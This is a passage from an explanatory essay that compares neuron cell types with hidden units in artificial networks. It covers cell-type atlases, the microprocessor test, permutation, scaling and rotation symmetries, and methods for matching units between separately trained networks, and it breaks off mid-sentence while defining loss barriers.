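Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with two power laws. If a region has *N* neurons and *T* types, then

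*T* = *cN*ᵏ

where *c* is a constant and the exponent *k* determines how quickly new types appear as regions get larger. In the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus the relation is sublinear, meaning that *k* is less than 1. In the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum it is superlinear, with *k* greater than 1. To see how much this matters, compare two regions, one with 100 times as many neurons as the other. An exponent of 0.5 would give the larger region 10 times as many types, and an exponent of 1.2 would give it about 250 times as many. (Both exponents are illustrations, not measurements.)

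Chen and Macosko explain this by dividing the brain into two subsystems. The "learning subsystem" runs a few general-purpose learning algorithms on many copies of the same small circuits. What a patch of cortex represents, such as faces or music, depends mostly on its inputs and the animal's experience, so evolution can enlarge the cortex by adding more copies. The "steering subsystem" handles needs and reflexes that an animal can't safely learn by trial and error. Swallowing, for example, requires a circuit in the medulla to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while tracking breathing, so that food does not enter the airway. This circuit has little other use. They argue that each such job needs its own circuitry, and therefore its own cell types.

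The cell-type counts are measurements, but the division into two subsystems is a proposal, which Chen and Macosko credit partly to discussions with Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI. The steering subsystem has some independent support. Researchers have made rodents thirsty, itchy or nauseous by stimulating particular groups of cells there, as others have made mice hungry.

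The counts are uncertain, however, because they depend on where the software stops splitting clusters. Yao and colleagues found that the lower part of the brain has more cell types than the upper part, and that they are more closely related. A stricter threshold would therefore probably merge more clusters in the hypothalamus than in the cortex, which would narrow the gap between their counts. Chen and Macosko, though, call the types in the hypothalamus and brainstem highly discrete.

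The cortex is not completely uniform either. In *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2024) measured the activity of 104 marker genes in about 4.2 million cortical neurons. They divided the cortex into 37 areas and found no fine type of excitatory neuron that was specific to one area. Most types occurred in six to twelve areas. But the proportions of types often changed abruptly at area borders, and the team could usually identify which area a small piece of cortex came from by its mix of types. Areas with similar mixes also tended to be strongly connected to each other.

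When the team then removed both eyes from newborn mice, the mix of cell types in the visual areas shifted towards that of neighbouring areas. So even the modest differences between cortical areas depend partly on the input those areas receive.

Chen and Macosko think that current AI models, including large language models, resemble the learning subsystem. Both improve mainly by adding more of the same parts and training them. If that's right, the parts of the brain most like trained networks are the ones where cell type reveals least about what a neuron has learned to represent. Knowing that a neuron is an excitatory cell in layer 5 of the cortex is a bit like knowing that a unit is in the twentieth MLP block of a transformer. Either fact narrows down where the inputs come from and where the output goes, but not whether the neuron or unit responds to faces. An equivalent of a marker gene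 for hidden units would probably help researchers much less than the example of AgRP neurons suggests.

In the cortex, a neuron's location reveals more about its function than its cell type does. Signals from the eyes normally reach the same area in every mouse, so a neuroscientist knows roughly what kind of information a neuron there receives, though not which pattern it has come to respond to most strongly.

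### What a cell type leaves out

Many cell types have no sharp boundaries. Yao and colleagues found that the neurons of the hypothalamus and extended amygdala change gradually from front to back. Clustering software must still place boundaries along such a gradient, so two cells on either side of a boundary may have more in common than two cells at opposite ends of the same cluster. The Transmitter's *Where do cell states end and cell types begin?* points out that researchers designed these algorithms to find discrete groups, so they tend to overlook gradual change. It is often unclear whether a gradient contains several subtypes or a single type whose cells adjust to their surroundings.

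Gene expression also changes with a neuron's recent activity. Cell types are meant to be lasting and cell states temporary, but an RNA measurement captures both at a single moment. Some changes caused by experience last a long time, which makes them even harder to distinguish from cell type. The Transmitter's essay mentions unpublished work in which clustering picked out neurons that were in a seizure. If the experimenters hadn't known about the seizures, they could easily have classified these neurons as a new cell type.

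Dylan Kotliar and colleagues tried to separate the two with matrix factorization. Ordinary clustering puts each cell in one group. Their method instead describes a cell's gene expression as a sum of several programs, each a set of genes that rise and fall together:

expression ≈ *a*₁ × (program 1) + *a*₂ × (program 2) + …

One program may reflect the cell's type and another its recent activity, and the *a*'s are the amounts of each. In the visual cortex of mice that had spent time in darkness or in light, the method identified programs that depend on neural activity, some within a single cell type and others shared by several. A cell can therefore keep its type label while its state changes, although someone still has to decide which programs count as identity.

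Despite this problem, Zeng would define cell types by RNA first and study their functions afterwards. According to the Simons Foundation, she argues that a neuron's electrical behaviour can change much faster than its gene expression, so gene expression is the more stable basis for a catalogue.

That order works only if cells with different functions also differ in their RNA, and sometimes they don't. In 2020, Ed Callaway, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, published a study of two populations of neurons that respond differently to visual stimuli and send their axons to different visual areas. He hoped to find a genetic difference that would let his team target each population, but when they sequenced the cells, the two populations did not form separate clusters. Callaway suspects that such differences are easier to find deep in the brain than in the cortex, because development may fix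 the deeper circuits more firmly.

Conversely, two cells that look different in an atlas may do the same job. Eve Marder's work on the crab's digestive system showed that different combinations of ion channels and different circuit arrangements can produce the same output. Callaway's working rule is that two populations that look, function and connect alike are probably the same type, even if their RNA forms two clusters. Georg Keller, a neuroscientist in Basel, would give most weight to the computation a cell performs. Both positions are reasonable, but defining a type partly by its function makes it a less independent guide to that function.

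The idea that each neuron has one function is doubtful in the parts of the cortex that deal with rules and plans. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex show *mixed selectivity*, meaning that they respond to combinations of things. A neuron might fire strongly for a picture while a monkey is following one rule, but hardly at all for the same picture under another rule. A neighbouring neuron of the same type may respond most strongly to a different combination. No short label such as "picture neuron" or "rule neuron" fits either of them, and researchers usually have to look at many such cells together to tell which picture the monkey is seeing or which rule it is following. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, a paper mainly about a computer chip, note that careful studies of individual brain areas have often found very varied responses.

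Neurons with mixed selectivity look much like the polysemantic neurons of artificial networks. If they are as common in the cortex as they seem, neuroscientists would still face the problem that polysemantic neurons pose, even with genetic labels.

### What a cell type still constrains

Cell types are still informative in the cortex. A neuron's type largely determines whether it excites or inhibits other cells, and limits where its axon can go. It can also show how the neuron influences other cells, even if the information the neuron carries depends on learning. For example, inhibitory neurons that make the protein parvalbumin play a key part in controlling the gain of other cortical neurons, which is how strongly they respond to a given input. Turning down a neuron's gain weakens its responses without changing which inputs it responds to most. Researchers can therefore learn something general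 about parvalbumin neurons without knowing what the cells around them represent.

Cell types can also predict how activity changes over time. The habenula, a small structure deep in the brain, is involved in avoiding stress and making decisions. Karl Deisseroth's laboratory used gene expression to divide its neurons into four populations, marked by the genes *TAC1*, *CHAT*, *TH* and *CALB1*. The Simons Foundation reports that the four populations sent their axons to different parts of the next structure in the pathway and played different roles when mice made decisions. The *TAC1* neurons increased their activity from trial to trial. In the team's model they behaved as a line attractor, a system that can settle at any point along a range and so can keep a running record. The *TH* neurons behaved like a point attractor, which keeps returning to the same level. Because the marker genes were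 measured separately from the activity, this is good evidence that the types reflect differences in function.

Some neurons in the visual cortex seem to signal that a stimulus was stronger than the animal expected, and others that it was weaker. Keller's group tagged neurons with a fluorescent marker according to which of these they signaled, sequenced them, and found enough difference in gene expression to separate the two kinds. The next step is to design viruses that target only one kind, so that experimenters can test whether the brain needs it to compare what it expects with what it sees. Callaway, by contrast, had no such genetic target available.

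The best argument for cell types is probably that they make such tests possible. An experimenter doesn't need to know what a type does before switching it on or off, and the result applies to the same type in other animals. The experiments on D1 neurons show that this works even in the striatum, which Chen and Macosko count as part of the learning subsystem. Knowing the type of these neurons is a far better starting point than having an unlabelled set, though it doesn't reveal which movements an animal has learned.

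### The microprocessor test

Nobody fully understands a brain, so it is hard to check how much neuroscience's methods reveal about one. Jonas and Kording therefore tried them on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's games console. A team called Visual6502 had photographed the chip and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it running games. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

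An electrical engineering student can explain how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. To add two numbers, it sends them from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether a neuroscientist's methods would lead to this explanation.

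They began with earlier work that had used an algorithm for finding cell types in a connectome to sort the transistors in part of the chip by their connections. One group consisted of clocked transistors, which hold the chip's state. Two more groups served mostly as inverters, which turn ones into zeros and zeros into ones. Another group controlled whether three of the registers took data from a shared line or put data onto it.

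This result is better than the paper's reputation suggests. The algorithm used only the wiring, and it found groups that differed in function. But the chip physically has only one type of transistor, and the groups did not show how the parts combine to carry out an instruction. For example, knowing which transistors are inverters would not tell us that some of them belong to an adder.

Regions gave mixed results too. Jonas and Kording averaged the activity in five areas whose functions they already knew, then used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one area improves predictions of activity in another. The analysis correctly showed the decoder affecting the status bits and the registers affecting the accumulator, itself a register that holds results. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. Even with the right regions marked in advance,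 the method found only some of the connections between them and revealed little about what those connections carried.

Other methods were misleading. When Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time, 1,565 removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some of the rest stopped only one game, because those transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that the game happened to need. A careless experimenter might have concluded that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. Some transistors also changed their activity strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the five shown in the paper have no direct role in setting that brightness.

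Biologists have also applied this lesson outside neuroscience. *A dynamical perspective* compares the chip with single-cell studies of gene regulation. Researchers have learned a great deal about development and disease from these studies, but often still can't explain how the underlying networks work.

Jonas and Kording largely accept the objection that a brain is not a microprocessor, and they advise caution about generalising from one to the other. A small team designed the chip, whereas brains evolved, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. But they point out that brains, like the chip, have modules and rhythms, and they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

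The objection is stronger for landmarks. Neuroscientists can identify a cell type without looking at its wiring, but the algorithm had only the wiring to use. Its results show how much a researcher can learn from types based on connections, but they are weak evidence about how much labels such as an active AgRP gene reveal.

A second objection is that the chosen behaviour, starting up a video game, uses much of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording concede that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Studies of AgRP neurons come closer to this by comparing fed mice with hungry ones. Jonas and Kording answer that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to find a behaviour that needs only one aspect of the brain.

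The first objection is much weaker for artificial networks because the units in a layer, like the transistors on the chip, normally all work the same way and differ only in their connections. The chip may therefore be a better guide to networks than to brains. Lindsay proposes testing neuroscience's tools on artificial networks, which would avoid another difference between the chip and brains because a network's connections are learned in training rather than designed by an engineer. However, nobody has a complete explanation of a large trained network against which to check the results.

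## Why hidden units have no fixed identity

The units in a layer differ only in their weights, so reordering them along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes. Scaling some units or rotating the residual stream can also leave the output unchanged, so the strength of a unit's activation and the individual coordinates of the residual stream can be as arbitrary as the order of the units.

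### Reordering a layer

Take a network with one hidden layer:

*f*(*x*) = *W*₂ σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

Each hidden unit has a row of incoming weights in the matrix *W*₁, a constant in the list *b*₁ and a column of outgoing weights in *W*₂. The activation function σ acts on each unit separately.

A permutation matrix *P*, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, puts the units in a new order. Multiplying a list by *P* rearranges its entries. Multiplying the result by *P*ᵀ, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, puts them back. Now replace *W*₁ by *PW*₁, *b*₁ by *Pb*₁ and *W*₂ by *W*₂*P*ᵀ. The output becomes

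*W*₂*P*ᵀ σ(*PW*₁*x* + *Pb*₁) + *b*₂

= *W*₂*P*ᵀ σ(*P*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)) + *b*₂

= *W*₂*P*ᵀ*P* σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

= *W*₂ σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂

which is the original function. The third line follows from the second because σ treats every entry alike, so it makes no difference whether we rearrange the entries before or after applying it.

Here is an example with three ReLU units and the input *x* = (3, 2):

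| Unit | Incoming weights | Constant | Sum | Activation | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| C | −1, 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If *b*₂ is 1, the output is 8 − 3 + 0 + 1 = 6. If we store the units in the order C, A, B, the activations become (0, 4, 1) and the outgoing weights become (5, 2, −3), so the output is 0 + 8 − 3 + 1, which is still 6. The outgoing weights have to move with their units, because if we had reordered only the incoming weights and constants, the output would have been −6. The letters A, B and C exist only in the table, since a network's file has rows and columns without names.

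*Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) credits Robert Hecht-Nielsen with describing this symmetry in 1990. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), he also proved that researchers can restrict the possible weights to a set in which no two networks are reorderings of each other. A simple way is to store units in order of their constants, largest first. Every unit would then have a definite slot, but the slot would be little help in finding a car detector in another network, because the detector might have the third-largest constant in one network and the 900th-largest in the next.

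### How many orderings there are

Three units have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders. A layer of 4,096 units has 4096! orders, or about 10¹³⁰²⁰. Each hidden layer can be reordered independently, so the total for a network is the product of the counts for its hidden layers, provided that no two units in a layer have identical weights (*Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, 2019). For 32 layers of 4,096 units, the total is about 10⁴¹⁶⁶⁰⁰.

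Suppose the units carried labels, like the marker genes of neurons, that divided them into eight types of 512 units each. Someone matching two networks would then only have to consider reorderings within each type, of which there are (512!)⁸, or about 10⁹³³². The labels would rule out nearly all the original orderings, but they would only narrow the candidates for any one unit from 4,096 to 512, which provides three of the twelve bits needed to identify it.

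In the mammalian cortex, labels also narrow the search but don't identify individual cells. A mouse brain has roughly 140 million cells, so the average cluster in Yao and colleagues' atlas has about 26,000 members. Knowing the type is often enough, because most experiments are about a type of cell and any member will do. Labels on artificial units would be similarly useful if units of the same type did similar things, but less useful if every unit in the layer did something different.

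### Why separate training runs disagree

A unit's number identifies it within one checkpoint, but not across independent training runs. A run usually draws its random starting weights in the same way for every unit in a layer. Suppose we reordered the units in a set of starting weights and trained on the same data. Standard training methods treat all positions in the layer alike, so each unit would go through exactly the same changes, and training would produce the same network with its units in the new order. Both starting points were equally likely, so both final orders are too. If two runs each produce one car detector in a layer of 4,096 units, the chance that it has the same number in both is 1 in 4,096.

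Algorithms can undo a permutation of hidden units, but separately trained networks usually differ in more than the order of their units, because they don't compute exactly the same function. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) report evidence that units in networks trained from different seeds are not simply permutations of each other. Permutation symmetry explains why the unit numbers disagree, but whether a given unit has a counterpart in another network has to be tested empirically.

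### Scaling, signs and attention heads

ReLU units can also be rescaled, because ReLU(α*z*) = α ReLU(*z*) for any positive number α. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's output unchanged. If we double unit A's incoming weights to (2, 2) and its constant to −2, its activation rises from 4 to 8. Halving its outgoing weight to 1 then brings its contribution back to 8. The size of a ReLU unit's weights or activations is therefore a poor way to recognise it in another network.

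This freedom depends on the activation function. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which many transformers use, don't allow it. *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen, 1993) describes how units that use tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1, allow a change of sign instead. A unit whose output rises when it detects a car can do the same job as one whose output falls, if the outgoing weights also change sign.

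In tanh networks, reordering units and flipping the signs of their weights are almost the only changes that leave the network's function intact. Zhao and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain conditions, if two such networks give the same output for every possible input, their weights must match after some reordering and sign changes. Their units can therefore be paired one by one. ReLU networks can have additional, hidden symmetries. For instance, if a unit never becomes active, its outgoing weights can take any value.

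Attention heads can also change places, because the transformer adds up their outputs and the order of a sum doesn't matter. Inside a head, the coordinates are even less distinct than units. A head multiplies each token's vector by one matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. It then scores how relevant one token is to another by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other. These scores depend only on the product of the two matrices, so the coordinates of the queries can be mixed in almost any way without changing the scores, as long as the reverse mixture is applied to the keys. The same holds for the matrices that determine what the head copies and where it writes the result. It therefore makes little sense to ask what the fifth coordinate of a head's query stands for, although the head as a whole may have a clear function.

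Many current language models restrict this freedom with rotary position encoding, which turns each pair of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly which changes remain possible. In a head with 128 coordinates, the mixing matrix for queries and keys normally has 16,384 free numbers, but with rotary encoding it has only 128, because each pair can be rotated and scaled only by itself. The design also fixes a different turning speed for each pair, starting at one radian per token for the first and slowing for later pairs. These speeds are the same in every training run, so they give each pair a built-in mark that hidden units lack.

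### Neurons have natural axes, the residual stream does not

We can picture a layer's activations as a point in space, with one axis for each unit. Reordering the units swaps the axes. Rotating the space replaces every axis with a mixture of the old ones, but an activation function applied to each unit separately generally prevents a rotation from preserving what the network computes.

If two ReLU units have sums (1, −1), they output (1, 0). Rotating the sums by 45 degrees before applying ReLU gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged because neither number is negative. Rotating back then gives (1, −1), with the −1 that ReLU should have removed. Godfrey and colleagues proved that reordering and positive scaling are the only invertible linear changes that can be applied before a layer of ReLUs and undone afterward without changing the result. ReLU therefore distinguishes the unit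 axes from other directions, but not from one another.

They also tested this on a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy. They applied either a random reordering with scaling or a random rotation to one layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 passes through the data. The network recovered much better from the reordering and scaling than from the rotation. In another experiment, they counted how many axes in a larger classifier, ResNet-50, matched concepts people recognise. Rotating the axes reduced this number, but not in a modified version without an activation function at that point. This is good evidence that activation functions help make individual units interpretable, at least in image networks.

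The residual stream has no activation function of its own. Every layer reads from it and writes to it through a matrix of weights, so we can rotate the whole stream and build the reverse rotation into those matrices. The one complication is normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it. One common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by a measure of its length, which rotation does not change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to move that subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which leaves RMSNorm, so the stream can still be rotated.

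In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah at Anthropic randomly rotated the residual stream of a language model with 200 million parameters and adjusted the matrices to match. The rotation hardly changed the model's error, and changing the training seed made far more difference.

Trained models nonetheless use some coordinates of the stream differently from others. In a typical layer of the Anthropic model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, which would be very unlikely if features pointed in random directions. Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed just as well without extreme values in the stream, so the model doesn't need them. The team mainly suspects Adam, a popular training method that works coordinate by coordinate,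 setting a separate step size for each weight, but they did not prove that it is the cause. Adam treats all coordinates alike, so even if it causes the extreme values, it gives no reason to expect them at the same coordinate numbers in another run.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared the coordinates of nine small Pythia language models trained from different seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model's stream reconstructed another model's activations worse than a constant guess would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two streams, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on its own model. The fitted rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations, as we would expect if the coordinates were arbitrary.

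de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, found a small departure from this. They gave 627 sentences to 12 language models and paired each coordinate in one model with the coordinate in another that followed it most closely. On sentences that they had not used for pairing, the average correlation was 0.27. After a random rotation it was 0.25. The original coordinates did better in every pair of models, so the effect is probably real, and a test of the rotation as a whole could easily miss something so slight. But it is too weak to help much in finding a particular coordinate. The pairing also allowed any coordinate to match any other, so the result is about which axes recur and does not suggest that they keep their numbers.

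### What stays fixed in a transformer

Some parts of a transformer do keep their identity from one run to the next:

- **Layer order.** Each block works on what the earlier ones have written, so swapping two blocks normally changes the output. "Block 20" therefore means the same place in every run of the same design. For models of different depths, researchers often compare layers at the same fraction of the way through, as de Varda and colleagues did.
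- **Input tokens.** Two models with the same vocabulary give each token the same number, so researchers can show both exactly the same text and compare how their units respond.
- **Output vocabulary.** The outputs also stand for known tokens. A researcher can ask which next words a unit makes more likely, and the answer means the same thing in both models.
- **Token positions.** The third token is third in every model. An attention head that always looks at the previous token is therefore recognisable without knowing anything about the coordinates of the stream.

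Image networks have a similar fixed frame. *Interfaces and Modules* points out that we can reorder the channels of a convolutional network but not the positions within its filters, because moving those would produce a different filter. A unit that detects a dark patch to the left of a light one does so whatever its channel number.

A shared vocabulary fixes a model's inputs and outputs, but not how the model represents them in between. Each training run learns its own vector for the token "car", even if the token has the same number every time. In a small transformer, McCann kept the input and output weights identical across five runs and copied steering vectors, which are directions added to activations to change behaviour, from one run to another. The vectors transferred cleanly where the shared output weights constrained them. In the Pythia models, which did not share these weights, the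 copied vectors had the opposite of the intended effect. A shared vocabulary is therefore a less useful landmark than shared weights.

The original transformer's position encoding added a fixed list of numbers to each token's vector, and the numbers for each position were the same in every training run. This ties the coordinates of the residual stream to a frame shared across runs, because rotating the stream would also rotate the position signals. Rotary encoding acts inside the attention heads instead, so the stream can still be rotated freely. Neither scheme marks the hidden units of an MLP block, which we can reorder without changing anything else.

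### Which symmetries biology breaks

Real neurons differ from one another in ways that units don't, and they face constraints that units can avoid. Whittington and Dorrell match each biological constraint to the symmetry it breaks: wiring length and genetic cell types break permutation symmetry, limits on energy use break scale symmetry, and the fact that firing rates cannot be negative breaks rotation symmetry.

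Energy use is the simplest case. Spikes and strong connections both use energy, so two versions of a neuron that do the same job at different scales are no longer equally good. Artificial networks often have a comparable penalty on the squares of the weights. The squares of unit A's weights and constant in the table add up to 7, compared with 13 for the version with doubled incoming weights, so the original has the smaller penalty.

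Whittington and Dorrell show how nonnegative firing breaks rotational symmetry with an example of two neurons that must represent two independent quantities. Suppose each quantity varies evenly between −1 and 1. If each neuron represents one quantity, it needs a baseline of 1 to keep its firing from going below zero. If the neurons represent the two quantities rotated by 45 degrees, each responds to a mixture that can reach about −1.41, when both quantities are at an extreme together, so each neuron needs a baseline of about 1.41. Both arrangements carry the same information, but the mixed one requires 41% more firing on average, and 75% more energy if energy use grows with the square of the firing rate. The most efficient arrangement gives each neuron its own quantity.

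Whether mixed neurons use more energy depends on how the two quantities vary together. If their extremes never coincided, so that the possible pairs filled a circle instead of a square, every rotation would need the same baseline and mixed neurons would use no more energy. Whittington and Dorrell use this to explain why some neurons in the brain keep two variables separate while others do not.

In the example, either neuron can represent either quantity equally efficiently, so the neurons have become easy to interpret but still have no fixed identity. Breaking the permutation symmetry requires something that distinguishes the neurons themselves, such as location. Long axons take up space and energy, so it is efficient for neurons that work together to be close together, and a neuron's location then gives some information about its function. Networks trained with a penalty on wiring length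 develop maps like those of the visual cortex. Genetic cell types distinguish neurons more directly, by fixing whether a neuron excites or inhibits its targets regardless of what the animal later learns.

A ReLU network with a penalty on its weights may have readable units, but someone who retrains it still won't know where to find them.

### How much a single neuron can reveal

To show how single neurons can reveal a network's algorithm, Whittington and Dorrell borrow a variant of the XOR problem from other researchers. The network must classify four points by whether two coordinates, *x* and *y*, have the same sign. No straight line separates the two classes, so the network has to combine the coordinates to classify them from *x* and *y* alone. A third coordinate also identifies the class, because it is Δ for one class and −Δ for the other.

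A network can solve this task by reading the third coordinate with two hidden units, or by using four units that each respond to one point. With a penalty on squared weights, the two-unit solution has a penalty of 4/Δ and the four-unit solution 8/√(2 + Δ²). The two-unit solution has the lower penalty at Δ = 1 (4 versus about 4.6), but the four-unit solution does at Δ = 0.5 (about 5.3 versus 8). The penalties are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. The researchers who devised the task had found the same threshold by comparing how fast a network learns each solution. Anyone who looks at the hidden units can tell which solution the network has found without knowing how the units are numbered.

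The same approach should work in brains only if most biological details have little effect on the algorithm. Whittington and Dorrell argue that this is so, and compare the brain to a computer. A chip won't work unless engineers treat the silicon properly, but the treatment doesn't limit which programs the chip can run, whereas a shortage of memory does. They tentatively suspect that ion channels, dendrites, spikes and gene expression are mostly like the silicon, with exceptions such as neurons that compute with the exact timing of their spikes. They think that cortical layers and neurotransmitters affect how the brain implements an algorithm but not which one it uses. If they are right, a cell type can be an excellent landmark even where it doesn't affect the choice of algorithm, because it only has to mark the cell.

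Two theoretical papers propose conditions under which different networks must have matching single neurons. In *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026), every network that optimally implements a function must have the same single-neuron responses, roughly when those responses differ enough from one another that any rotation would make the code worse. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that if two sufficiently minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task, and their adjacent layers are the same up to a linear transformation, then their individual units must match too. If this applies to real networks, the task itself could help identify units, much as a marker gene helps identify cell types. But large models may be far from minimal, and neither result could fix the order of the units, because reordering them never changes how well a network does its task.

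Whittington and Dorrell say their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Testing it requires knowing both what a part of the brain computes and which algorithm it uses. In vision, researchers often know neither. Most of their evidence comes from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. Their two-neuron example has as many neurons as quantities. If a network represents more features than it has units, as in the superposition hypothesis, it can't have a separate unit for each feature, even if that would save energy.

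## Matching units between separately trained networks

Suppose two laboratories train the same image classifier from different seeds, and one of them finds a unit that detects cars. To look for its counterpart in the other network, they can compare the units' responses or their weights. Responses are easy to compare because both networks accept the same images. Weights are harder to compare because most of a unit's weights connect it to other hidden units, which are also numbered arbitrarily.

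### Matching by activations

To match units by their activations, researchers show both networks the same inputs and record the activations of every unit in a layer. For each pair of units, one from each network, they calculate the correlation between the two lists of activations. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, which is useful because a ReLU unit can be rescaled without changing the network's output.

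Here are made-up correlations between three units of one network (D, E and F) and three of another (R, S and T):

| | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If we pair each unit in the first network with its best partner in the second, D and E both get R, and S is left over. To pair them one to one, we can choose the pairing with the highest total correlation. Of the six possible pairings, D–S, E–R and F–T has the highest total, 2.2. D–R, E–S and F–T totals 1.8, and the other four total 1.3 or less. The best pairing gives D its second-best partner because E has no good partner other than R.

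A layer of 4,096 units has too many possible pairings to check, but finding the best one is a standard *linear assignment problem*, which efficient algorithms can solve without trying them all. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) use a close variant that minimises the squared differences between the activations of paired units, and they found that correlations worked equally well.

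One-to-one matching gives every unit a partner, including units that have no real counterpart, so researchers also have to check how good each match is. A large layer offers thousands of candidates, and some will match fairly well by chance. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) controlled for this by shuffling one model's activations so that the two models were compared on mismatched tokens, while each neuron kept the same overall spread of activations. The number of matched neurons grew systematically with model size when the tokens were aligned but not after the shuffle, so the matching procedure alone could not have produced the trend.

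### Convergent learning

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (*Convergent Learning*, 2015) used activation matching to test whether networks trained from different seeds learn the same features. They trained four copies of a classifier based on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of photos. Each copy classified about 58.7% of the test photos correctly.

Many units had a nearly perfect counterpart in another network, but others had none. The share of units with no match above a correlation of 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. The choice of correlation as the measure of similarity probably matters little. When the team used mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

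A unit can lack a partner because the two networks divide the same information among their units differently. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. Li and colleagues therefore predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Each prediction used an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. The penalty raised the prediction error from 0.17 to 0.24 in the first layer, but only from 0.37 to 0.39 in the second. So even where single units don't match, a small group in one network often carries the same information as a small group in the other.

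In the third to fifth layers, prediction was poor even without the penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different features there or the fitting had failed. The 92% figure shows that someone looking for a single matching unit in the middle of such a network will usually not find a close one. Because of this uncertainty, it doesn't show that most of those features were unique to one network.

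### Matching by weights

Weight matching needs no data. It is simplest in the first hidden layer, where both networks receive the same pixels in the same order, so two units with similar incoming weights compute similar things. In the second layer, the order of a unit's incoming weights depends on the order of the first-layer units, which differs between the networks. We can compare those weights only after matching the first layer.

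*Git Re-Basin* looks for the reorderings of all the hidden layers that bring the two networks' weights as close together as possible. Take two networks with two hidden layers each. Let *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ be the weight matrices of one and *B*₁, *B*₂ and *B*₃ those of the other, and let the permutation matrices *P*₁ and *P*₂ reorder the second network's hidden layers. The aim is to maximise

⟨*A*₁, *P*₁*B*₁⟩ + ⟨*A*₂, *P*₂*B*₂*P*₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨*A*₃, *B*₃*P*₂ᵀ⟩

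where ⟨*X*, *Y*⟩ means multiplying the corresponding entries of two matrices and adding up the products. Reordering doesn't change the size of the weights, so maximising this sum is the same as minimising the squared distance between the two networks.

The middle term contains both *P*₁ and *P*₂, so we can't choose them separately. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. They use an approximate procedure that works on one layer at a time:

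1. Start with the units of both networks in their existing order.
2. Choose a hidden layer and keep the order of all the others fixed.
3. Score every possible pair of units in that layer by how similar their incoming weights are, plus how similar their outgoing weights are. For the first layer, the table of scores is *A*₁*B*₁ᵀ + *A*₂ᵀ*P*₂*B*₂.
4. Solve the assignment problem for this table and reorder the layer accordingly.
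5. Go on to another layer, and repeat until the order no longer changes.

No step can lower the total, so the procedure eventually stops, though not always at the best solution. It usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

Ainsworth and colleagues also tried adjusting the permutations directly to reduce the errors of a network halfway between the two. This gave the best results but took far more computation.

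### Loss barriers and the permutation conjecture

A common test of an alignment is to average the two networks' weights and see whether the resulting network still works. Averaging usually fails if the units are in different orders, even when the networks compute the same function. The earlier example network with units A, B and C outputs 6 for the input (3, 2) and 14 for the input (2, 3), and so does a copy that stores the units in the order C, A, B. Averaging their weights produces a network that outputs 5 and 9 for those inputs.

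The *loss barrier* measures this damage. The loss, *L*, is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be all the weights of the two networks, and let λ go from 0 to 1 to produce every mixture of them. The barrier is the largest value of

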